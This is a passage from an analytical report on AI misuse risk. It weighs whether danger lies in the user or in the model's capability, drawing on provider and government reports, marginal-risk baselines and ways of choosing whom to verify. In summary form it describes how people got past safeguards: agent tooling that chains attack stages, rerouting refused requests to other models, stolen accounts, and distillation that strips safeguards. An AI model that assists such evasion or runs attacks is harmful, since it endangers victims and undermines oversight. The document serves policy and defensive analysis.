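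The cases support this claim about attribution fairly well. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's stronger claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The two undergraduates were studying computing and communications. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The hacktivist built a scanning tool and, with Claude's help, exploited an undocumented flaw in WordPress. None of them looks like a novice, and nobody knows what they could have done unaided.

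Some of the criminals are better evidence for the stronger claim. Anthropic reports that they often gave the AI a general goal and left the details to it, and may not have understood the systems they were robbing. Even so, the four cases mostly show a few fairly able people doing the work of a large team. That danger differs from the capability view's usual example, in which a model turns an untrained person into an expert. It is closer to the actor view's prediction that people slightly below danger level $D$ will cross it first.

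### What predicted risk among 832 banned accounts

A few selected cases cannot show whether skill matters in general. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

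They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three factors: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors, which makes the whole risk zero if any one factor is zero. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working, self-spreading attack. Multiplication would score this user at zero for lack of intent, although the model had given substantial help.

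An additive score makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it is less useful for comparing dangers. Serious harm requires intent, ability and opportunity together, so an account that lacks one could score fairly high while posing little real threat. Guru and colleagues state that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Technical skill was a weak predictor. The score being predicted already included skill, so the researchers removed that component and compared skill with the rest. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation ($0.28^2 \approx 0.08$). The number of techniques an account used was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. It also didn't matter whether people used Claude through a chat window, a coding tool or a direct software connection.

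The kind of technique mattered more. Most accounts used Claude to prepare, and 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted risk as well.

What people asked for predicted risk better than how skilled they were, which seems to support the capability view. But some of this link is probably built into the score, because an account that uses a model inside a victim's network will get a higher rating for the model's contribution and for impact. More importantly, Anthropic had banned all 832 accounts for malicious activity, so the study cannot test the role of intent, which is central to the actor view. A professional tester with a client's permission might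 also ask for help with lateral movement. The study shows which requests are most worrying among people already known to be misusing the model, but not how to distinguish them from everyone else.

Skill may also have taken a form the catalogue doesn't record. The highest-scoring account, at the maximum of 100, belonged to a suspected Chinese state-backed group whose campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work in attacks on about 30 companies, and a few of the attempts succeeded. The group used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues found that the software the group had built around Claude set it apart by letting the model carry out one stage of an attack after another.

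By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working among every type of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. An advantage that had belonged to a state-backed group had spread in less than a year. This strongly supports the capability view, although the capability came partly from free software that no AI provider controlled.

The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the study's first six months to 56% in the second six. Anthropic attributes this partly to less skilled people using models in live attacks, but says its detection may have improved.

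### What Google and the British authorities saw

Anthropic sees mainly what happens on its own service. Google also investigates break-ins at other companies, so it can sometimes find AI-assisted attacks that used someone else's model. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that criminals had prepared a mass attack using a zero-day. Google believes they used AI to find and exploit it, the first such case it had identified. It inferred this from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. It did not think the criminals had used its own Gemini model. Google worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw and may have prevented the attack. Chinese and North Korean state groups were also using AI to look for flaws. Most attackers, however, used models much as ordinary people do, for research and troubleshooting.

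In September, Google described an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) attributes the campaign only to a suspected financially motivated actor, while SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) names the criminal group TeamPCP. Both describe an attacker outside government working at a scale once associated with states.

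Two months later, Google reported what it believes was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google linked the operation to Russian speakers through comments in the code, but named no group or state. If an attack needs no human help once it has started, the operator's skill matters much less, at least for the kinds of flaws the system can exploit.

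More attempts did not always mean more successful attacks. After the makers of the PHP programming language fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Google found that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, though its count does not show how many of them AI helped to find.

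Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that it had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC also found that the attackers' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Attackers were running freely available hacking software on cheap open-weight models or on access from illegal resellers. They gained speed, persistence and lower costs, but their activity was noisy and therefore easy to detect.

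The NCSC's finding probably seems at odds with the zero-days in the company reports because they describe different groups of attacks. The NCSC summarised incidents across many British organisations, while Anthropic and Google picked out their most striking cases. If so, the ordinary AI-assisted attack is an old kind of attack that has become easier to carry out. Restricting the strongest models or checking their customers would do little to stop such attacks, whereas the NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

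The agency was more specific about the people involved in an earlier warning, reported in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, linked the growing risk to the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". This fits the view that the risk lies mainly in the user, but the warning concerned discovering new flaws, which is harder than exploiting old ones.

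### Scientists whose purpose nobody could establish

Anthropic published five cases of users whose biology work could have supported weapons development. It believes no company had previously published such evidence about its own service. All five cases involved working scientists or their grant applications, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the users intended harm.

| Research | What happened |
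|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Filters blocked help with the grant application, but Claude later helped to edit research papers |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom toxins, with software to modify them | Mostly unblocked |
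| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly unblocked |

Each project had a plausible peaceful use. Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes severe pain, has no licensed treatment, and research on how the virus gains strength could help scientists develop one. The same experiments could also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic was more suspicious than usual because civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports, which could have been concealment or ordinary caution about sensitive work.

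The scientists may not have known the final purpose. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a researcher would answer honestly if asked about their identity and intentions, and the answers would give no warning. Anthropic also observes that users who openly state harmful intent are usually not very sophisticated, so the most capable users may be those whose conversations look most innocent.

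The toxin cases show the weakness of a restriction aimed at novices. Anthropic had built its filter to keep beginners away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and by design it let through trained scientists working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot allow beneficial research of this kind while preventing harmful uses, and that only programmes for trusted users can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

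That conclusion is a large concession to the actor view from a company whose safety framework starts with capabilities. But the five cases don't show that verification would have been enough. These scientists apparently had real laboratories and grants, and a provider that confirmed this would still have to decide which governments and institutes to trust. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from places where it isn't offered, which is much easier to establish than what they meant to do with a toxin.

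Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses. Anthropic does not regard the cases as a sign that a biological attack is imminent, and they contain no evidence of an attack or of a novice trying to make a weapon. However, it chose them to illustrate difficult judgements, so they would not include a crude request that its filters blocked.

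### What the absence of Fable and Mythos can show

Only one case of misuse that Anthropic reported, a case of copying, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. These are the company's strongest and most tightly controlled models, so this could mean that access tiers work.

The absence of recorded Mythos misuse could have other explanations. Few organisations had access to Mythos. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, a tier with 2,000 accounts would contain 0.2 attackers on average, even if the provider admitted people at random. Mythos 5 also came out only in June 2026, and the record ends in August. Attackers may not have needed the strongest models, given what they managed with the others. Any misuse that Anthropic failed to notice would also be missing from the record.

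The finding also cannot show which kind of control worked, since Fable relies mainly on filters and Mythos mainly on vetting. No misuse was detected on either, which could be true whether the filters were good, the vetting was good, both were or neither was.

Cases where someone wanted a restricted capability and didn't get it are more informative. A Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously attacked hotel booking platforms tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model in more than a dozen ways. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic judged that the weaker models provided mainly clerical help. In both cases, the restriction reduced what the actor gained but didn't make the actor give up.

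Restrictions at one company can also send people to another. The chikungunya application came through a service for life scientists that began sending requests to other companies' models when it expected Claude to refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the service, but the operator returned within days. Organised groups get access to commercial models through false, pooled or stolen accounts, which complicates identity checks. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that black-market prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Prices may have risen because providers are making such accounts scarcer or because more criminals want them.

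### Copying a model without its safeguards

The exception involving Fable was an attempt at distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when a competitor does it covertly and on an industrial scale. Between February and September 2026, it reported such campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

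Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wanted to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models. It started with Fable but eventually gave up on it because its safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. This is the clearest evidence in the record that a capability restriction can defeat a skilled and well-funded organisation, and that such an organisation will look for the least guarded model that meets its needs.

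The risk from copying a model does not lie clearly in either the user or the capability granted. An engineer who copies a model to build a better commercial product may not intend any attack, but the copy does not inherit the original's safeguards. If the company releases the copy with open weights, people who could never have passed a provider's checks can use it. Anthropic's research suggests that a copy can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either subject. If so, a filter for dangerous topics would miss much of the problem, and the provider would have to identify the organisation behind the accounts. Anthropic competes with the companies that do this copying, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

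### How each view reads the record

People who hold the actor view can point out that the serious cases involve states, criminal groups and people with a cause, most of whom had some relevant skill. Much of the help they wanted from AI was also ordinary. One user had Claude find suppliers, compare prices and draft letters in order to get restricted goods to Russian government and defence customers, and Anthropic admits that each request looked mundane. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. No single exchange revealed the fraud. A provider could not have prevented either operation by withholding a dangerous capability, because the operations used Claude for office work and conversation.

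Those who hold the capability view can answer that these people were there before the tools were. The hacktivist presumably had the same political grievances without Claude, but could not have attacked 42 organisations alone. Attackers are also taking on targets that were previously not worth the effort, as Klempner's rule about persistence would predict when attacks take less effort.

On hacking, the actor view is stronger, at least as a guide to what providers should do. Writing and running software was the capability that helped the hacktivist most, and a provider that withheld it would lose most of its programmers as customers. Restrictions still make sense for narrower abilities, such as finding zero-days in security products. But the record gives little support to the actor view's assumption that dangerous people would do the same harm at any level of access. The hacktivist and the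 criminals appear to have done much more harm because of the access they had.

The biology cases do not help settle whether the risk lies mainly in the user or in the capability. Trained scientists, including some with links to military or state institutions, have gotten around restrictions to use American models, but the cases do not show whether any of these scientists is dangerous or whether a model has brought a dangerous person closer to a weapon.

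### Attempts that nobody counted

These records include only misuse that somebody detected. Suppose 100 skilled and 100 unskilled attackers use a model, and the provider catches 10% of the skilled attackers and 50% of the unskilled ones. It would find 10 skilled attackers and 50 unskilled ones, and might conclude that five out of six attackers were unskilled when the true share was half.

Publication can distort the picture in the other direction, because a company that reports only its most notable cases will favour state groups and inventive criminals over clumsy beginners it quickly banned. Since the sizes of these opposing effects are unknown, nobody can use the published cases to estimate what share of attackers are novices. Guru and colleagues had a much larger sample, but they included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours people who used Claude heavily.

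The records also lack a count of attempts. To show that AI makes a certain type of attacker more dangerous, an analyst would need to know how many such people tried, how many were stopped by a refusal, and how many succeeded with AI and without it. Anthropic can count the hacktivist's breaches, but not the activists who asked for similar help, got nowhere and gave up. It also cannot track anyone who moves to an open-weight model, as the NCSC's findings suggest many attackers have.

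Companies also have an interest in what they publish. A report of a thwarted spy ring makes a company's model look powerful and the company look vigilant, and Anthropic's finding that its best-guarded models saw almost no misuse is convenient for a company that sells them. These interests are no reason to disbelieve the cases, some of which match what outside investigators found. Microsoft, for example, had already described the Russian group's attacks on hotel guests.

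The evidence is also ageing quickly. The 832 accounts date from before April 2026, and most of the cases in the September report involve models that Anthropic has since surpassed. On 1 December Britain's NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Its title alone is a reason not to assume that next year's attackers will gain only what last year's did. Companies could make their next reports much more useful by publishing how many accounts they investigated, how many they banned for each kind of misuse, and how often a refusal seemed to end the attempt.

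## Marginal risk depends on the baseline and on the actor

To say how much harm a model added to an attack, an analyst has to decide what the attacker would have used without it, such as a search engine, a chatbot from three years ago or a rival company's latest model. The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on that choice, and the added harm also varies with the attacker.

### What the comparison was for

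*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) applies the concept of marginal risk, already used by engineers in transport and nuclear energy, to open-weight AI models. Here, marginal risk means how much these models increase the harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already allow. "Marginal" has its economic meaning of "additional", so a marginal risk can be large.

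Under Kapoor and colleagues' procedure, an analyst first names the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources, and describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase that risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the result. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that those six studies alone could not show an increase in risk, not that their findings were wrong.

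They then tried the procedure on two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown that malicious users were succeeding with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open models let people without technical skill make them of anyone they chose, often on a laptop or phone. The number of people able to commit an existing crime had grown, as the capability view predicts.

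The verdict on software flaws was reasonable in February 2024, but it is a poor guide now that Britain's NCSC has seen attackers running free hacking software on cheap open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues supported it with an observation that still holds. They noted that the existing risk depends heavily on the attacker's resources, because sophisticated attackers often automate the search for flaws already. A single figure for all attackers therefore averages over people with very different resources and existing abilities.

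### One class of actor at a time

It is clearer to work out the marginal risk separately for each class of actor and add the results. For one class, it is

$$\Delta R = n\,(p_1 - p_0)\,H.$$

Here $n$ is the number of actors who attempt an attack in a year, $p_0$ is each actor's chance of success with the baseline tools, $p_1$ is that chance with the new model, and $H$ is the harm a successful attack does. The figures below are invented and use the same $H$ for every successful attack.

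| | 10,000 weak actors | 5 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the model | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.001% | 45% |
| Gain as a ratio | 10-fold | 1.125-fold |
| Expected successes without the model | 0.01 | 2 |
| Expected successes with the model | 0.1 | 2.25 |
| Expected successes added | 0.09 | 0.25 |

People who hold the capability view and people who hold the actor view could both describe the same model correctly. The first group could report that it makes weak actors ten times as likely to succeed and barely helps strong ones, while the second could report that strong actors account for nearly three quarters of the added attacks.

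For judging harm, the difference is the right measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the point with heart attacks and shark attacks: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The two measures are connected by the size of the existing risk. If $R_0$ is the risk from a class of actor before the model, and $r$ is the ratio by which the model multiplies it, then

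$$\Delta R = R_0\,(r - 1).$$

The ratio is larger for weak actors than for strong ones, but it multiplies a tiny existing risk, whereas strong actors already pose a big one. Converting a trial result such as the 1.4-fold gain in the Cambridge laboratory into a risk therefore also requires an estimate of the starting chance.

Ratios are still useful as a warning. If the next model brought the same proportional gains again, the strong actors would add another 0.28 successes, but the weak actors would go from 0.1 to 1 and add 0.9. The ranking would reverse after one more release, and an analyst who looked only at the first set of differences would have no reason to expect it. The ranking also depends on the number of weak actors. With about 28,000 instead of 10,000, the two groups would add equal risk from the start. If an attack by a strong group did ten times as much harm as one by a weak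 actor, equal risk would require about 280,000 weak actors.

The two measures can agree. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, AI increases skilled attempts by science and engineering graduates by a factor of 22 and doubles those by biology PhDs. The graduates' increase is larger by either measure because the two groups start with similar levels of risk. Anyone who thinks strong actors account for most of the marginal risk is therefore assuming that they already account for most of the existing risk. That assumption is easy to defend for hacking but much harder to defend for biological weapons.

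Righetti's figures also reveal a weakness in the formula, which holds the number of attackers and the harm constant. Of the 0.126 attempts a year that AI adds among graduates, greater skill alone accounts for 0.060. The rest comes from his assumption that twice as many skilled graduates would try. The fuller version is

$$\Delta R = n_1 p_1 H_1 - n_0 p_0 H_0,$$

where the subscripts mark the values with and without the model.

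In hacking, the short version can miss nearly all of AI's effect. Suppose the cybercrime syndicate that succeeds 60% of the time makes ten attacks a year. If AI raises its success rate to 62% and lets it make 30 attacks, its expected successes rise from 6 to 18.6 a year. An analyst who held the number of attacks at ten would find an increase of only 0.2, instead of 12.6. Most tests before release measure only the change in $p$, so they will understate how much AI helps people who are already competent but short of time.

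### Which year to compare with

The starting chance, $p_0$, depends on which tools the analyst assumes the attacker already has. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviews developers' safety policies and finds that the developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

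Even baselines tied to a fixed date differ between developers. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a world that has the best models of 2023. A chatbot released in early 2023 would therefore add to the risk under OpenAI's wording but belong to the baseline under Anthropic's.

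A more serious problem with a post-AI baseline is that it changes as new models are released. Suppose the expected number of attacks of some kind is 0.010 a year without AI, and developers refuse to release any model that adds more than 0.005. They then release twenty models, one after another, and each adds 0.004.

| Release | Expected attacks a year | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
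|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.014 | 0.004, within the limit | 0.004, within the limit |
| 2nd | 0.018 | 0.004, within the limit | 0.008, over the limit |
| 10th | 0.050 | 0.004, within the limit | 0.040, over the limit |
| 20th | 0.090 | 0.004, within the limit | 0.080, over the limit |

Every release passes when measured against the post-AI baseline, yet the danger ends up nine times as high as it began. Against the pre-AI baseline, developers would have had to stop or add safeguards at the second release. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, points out that a developer can pass a test against the post-AI baseline by taking smaller steps, without slowing down. A model that adds 0.008 fails, but would pass if the developer released the same improvement in two halves. Having several developers makes this worse, because if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a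 month, the total rises by about 10%.

All of this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, acknowledged the problem in June 2025 and called it "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still lack a shared baseline and warns that a shifting baseline could let absolute risk rise unnoticed.

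A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Forum argues that it could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards, and that companies could hardly maintain it without common standards. A fixed baseline also ignores changes unrelated to AI. If DNA synthesis gets cheaper, an attacker in 2026 is more capable than one in 2021 even without AI, so comparing the two would overstate the model's effect. Researchers would also struggle to recruit a true pre-AI control group now, since people who have spent two years studying with chatbots bring what they learned into the trial.

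The two baselines suit different decisions. A government can use the pre-AI figure to judge how much more dangerous AI as a whole has made the world, while a company can use the post-AI figure to judge whether withholding one more model would protect anyone. If a company publishes only the post-AI figure, readers can't see the total risk AI has added, and nobody else is well placed to work it out.

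### When the baseline is a rival's model

Some companies also include competitors' models in the baseline for their safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, GovAI, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of 13 organisations and found that at least six referred to marginal risk in this way, openly or by implication. The idea is that if a rival already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, attackers will use that one, and a careful company's restrictions will achieve little.

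Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained the most explicit of these clauses, under which the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. As of late 2026, the policy no longer includes it. The table gives the latest wording found for each company. For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, that wording was in force in October 2025 and may have changed since.

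| Developer | How other models affect its decisions | Date of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It must disclose its comparison with competitors if it relies on marginal risk to proceed when industry-wide risk is high | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security if a model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security | September 2025 |
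| Meta | A model is critical only if the attack would not happen without "this particular model" | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | February 2025 |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models | February 2025 |

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions to OpenAI's clause. The company would first confirm rigorously that the risk had changed, judge that its adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause probably still stands, because in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document it published the same day,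 written to satisfy American and European law, sets rules for accepting leftover risk that do not mention rivals.

Anthropic's change is less of a retreat from the idea than it looks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to plan strong future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors did less. It now plans weaker ones and will adopt the stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower any existing safeguard, and it promises to keep those against chemical and biological misuse whatever competitors do. But its plans for more demanding protections, such as security against theft by states, depend on competitors at least as much as before. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

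The new policy does make such reasoning harder to hide. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also commits to saying when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

To use a rival's model as the baseline, a company would have to show that the rival's model has the dangerous capability and weaker safeguards, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Anthropic was not sure whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold when it released the model, and competitors keep some of their safeguards confidential.

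Even with perfect information, the total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Different attackers are likely to fail different conditions. An amateur may know only the most famous chatbot and struggle to set up anything else, so a famous company that relaxes its safeguards gives that person something new. An organised group will know what is available, but it can also combine models, using one for tasks that another does badly or refuses. So the argument that attackers could get the same help elsewhere is weakest for amateurs, who are the people that proponents of the capability view worry about, and it isn't quite right for professionals.

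OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival helps only a little. If every company made the same promise and one defected, the others could all lower their safeguards to slightly above the defector's level without breaking the promise. More strangely, if two models can each enable the same attack, neither counts as critical under Meta's test, however many people the attack might kill, because the attack would still happen if either model were unavailable. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

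### Open-weight models and who can switch to them

An open-weight model is the most durable kind of rival because its developer cannot withdraw it. Open models lag behind closed ones, and in 2024 the research group Epoch AI put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a European think tank, described mixed signals in mid-2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly caught up but Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. Nobody seems to have published a separate figure for dangerous skills, but the 2024 range suggests that the gap may be much wider for some of them. Klempner's claim that open models trail furthest on the hardest technical problems also supports this.

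How much open-weight models raise the baseline depends on who is attacking. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success without AI, 8% with the best open-weight model and 10% with a closed model whose safeguards have failed. A group that can run the open model already has an 8% chance, so good safeguards on the closed model reduce the group's chance by only 2 percentage points. For someone who can't run the open model, or doesn't think to use it, the same safeguards reduce the chance by 8 points.

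A restriction on a closed model therefore does more against amateurs than against organised groups, even if the groups are more dangerous. This gives the actor view some support, since skilled people can do much of their harm whatever access a provider allows them, up to the level of the best open model. Beyond that level, a restriction still hinders them, as it did Zhipu when it tried to copy Claude Fable. A state with its own specialists may have a starting chance well above 8%, in which case neither model matters much.

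Who can switch and who can't is also changing. The biggest open models need expensive hardware, but Kapoor and colleagues note that companies host open models and rent them out. An amateur who finds a host offering a model without safeguards has the same baseline as the organised group, so convenience affects the baseline as much as ability does. Hosts know which models they are running, so developers could ask them to monitor use.

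Safeguards on closed models therefore mostly delay access to new capabilities. If open models are half a year behind, restricting a new capability gives defenders about half a year before anyone can have it. In cybersecurity, that may be enough time to find and fix many of the flaws the new model would have exposed. The delay helps less in biology, because nobody can develop and stockpile vaccines that fast. The benefit disappears if another company copies the model and releases the copy.

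The first open release of a dangerous capability therefore deserves by far the closest scrutiny, because it permanently changes the baseline for everyone. Every later model with the same capability will look almost harmless by comparison. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards can fail. A fair comparison between open and closed models has to account for how well those safeguards work in practice.

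### Does the comparison excuse shared danger?

Critics think the marginal-risk approach lets developers off too lightly. *Marginal risk is BS* describes a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is equally careless would not make this acceptable. The post also argues that if everyone reasons from what others are doing, nobody tries to agree on stopping.

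The moral point is right, but the example doesn't quite work as an objection to using marginal risk. Two such laboratories have a combined 1.99% chance of starting a pandemic in a given month, so the second adds 0.99 percentage points to the first's 1%. If marginal risk is calculated correctly, the second laboratory is almost as hard to justify as the first.

The excuse works only when the dangers overlap, so that any one source could cause the harm alone. A commenter on the post gave an example about superintelligent AI rather than misuse. Suppose that each developer has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and that the first such system has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The commenter was correcting the post's assumption that a developer's share of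 the risk would be larger, and the post's author accepted the correction. Yet the example supports the critics more than the laboratory, because the third developer adds little only when the total risk is already very high.

If two companies' models give attackers the same unguarded help, the attacks would stop only if both models were removed, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who dies of cancer after breathing asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have died anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

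There is a good argument for comparing a model's answers with what an attacker could already find elsewhere. Language models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet, as Kapoor and colleagues observe. A provider that counted all the harm an attacker might do with an answer, instead of only the harm the answer adds, would have to refuse most questions about microbiology. This is why $H$ in the earlier rule for refusing everyone, $pH > (1-p)B$, was the harm an answer adds. If $H$ included all the harm, the same rule would support closing public libraries. A restriction takes something from honest users, so it is justified only if it prevents harm that would otherwise happen.

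The objection therefore rules out using a rival as the baseline, but not comparison in general. To deal with overlap, assessors should compare a world that has all of the models with a world that has none. For the two companies, that calculation would count all of the attacks, and neither company could use the other as its baseline. No developer can act on the result alone, which is a reason for regulators to make the calculation. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Someone would have to decide what level is unacceptable, and total risk is hard to measure for catastrophes that have hardly ever happened.

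## Where verification effort should go

There are never enough reviewers to examine every user closely. Whatever level of risk a company or government accepts, someone has to choose which users to examine, and the two views lead to different choices.

On the actor view, even an account that never asks for anything alarming could belong to a dangerous person. The provider should therefore check customers when they sign up and watch their accounts over time. It should also share intelligence with other companies and governments, because an operation that looks innocent on one service may look suspicious when combined with what others know.

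On the capability view, the provider should block a short list of outputs for everyone and check only the people who ask it to lift a block, so most users would never have to prove who they are.

The second approach examines far fewer people. That matters because people planning serious harm are so rare that even an accurate check flags mostly innocent people.

### Checking everyone or checking those who ask

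Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to bad actors. Its check catches 90% of bad actors and wrongly flags 1% of other users. Let $p$ again be the share of users who would cause harm, $t$ the share of those users that the check catches, and $f$ the share of honest users it flags. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}.$$

Now suppose 20,000 of the accounts ask for a sensitive capability, and 80 of the 100 bad actors are among them. All these figures are invented. The provider can run its check on every account or only on those that ask.

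| | Check every account | Check only those who ask |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Bad actors among them | 100 | 80 |
| Bad actors caught | 90 | 72 |
| Honest users flagged | about 100,000 | about 200 |
| Flags that are right | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 4 |
| Bad actors not caught | 10 | 28 |

The check is equally accurate in both columns, but bad actors make up 1 in 100,000 of all accounts and 1 in 250 of those that ask for the capability. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each flag, reviewing the flags takes about 50,000 hours when the provider checks everyone and about 136 when it checks only those who ask. To get 1 flag in 4 right while checking everyone, the provider would have to reduce false alarms from 1 honest user in 100 to about 1 in 40,000.

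However, the narrower check misses 28 bad actors instead of 10, and 20 of the 28 were never checked because they didn't ask for the capability. They may have wanted only ordinary help, like the user who had Claude find suppliers of restricted goods for Russian customers. If only 20 of the 100 bad actors asked for the capability, the narrower check would catch 18 of them, about 1 flag in 12 would be correct, and 82 bad actors would get past. The case for the narrower check therefore depends on most bad actors having to ask. That is believable for help with a pandemic pathogen, since people who need help with a dangerous step have to describe it, but much less believable for fraud.

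Supporters of the actor view can also point out that a provider could run more than one check. If it ran a second check of the same accuracy on the accounts that the first one flagged, 81 bad actors and about 1,000 honest users would remain. A third check would leave about 73 bad actors, as many as the narrow check catches, and only about 10 honest users.

Combining checks works only if they fail independently. A forged passport that passes one document check will probably pass the next, whereas several months of account activity provide fairly independent evidence. Monitoring what customers do is therefore more useful than asking them for more documents.

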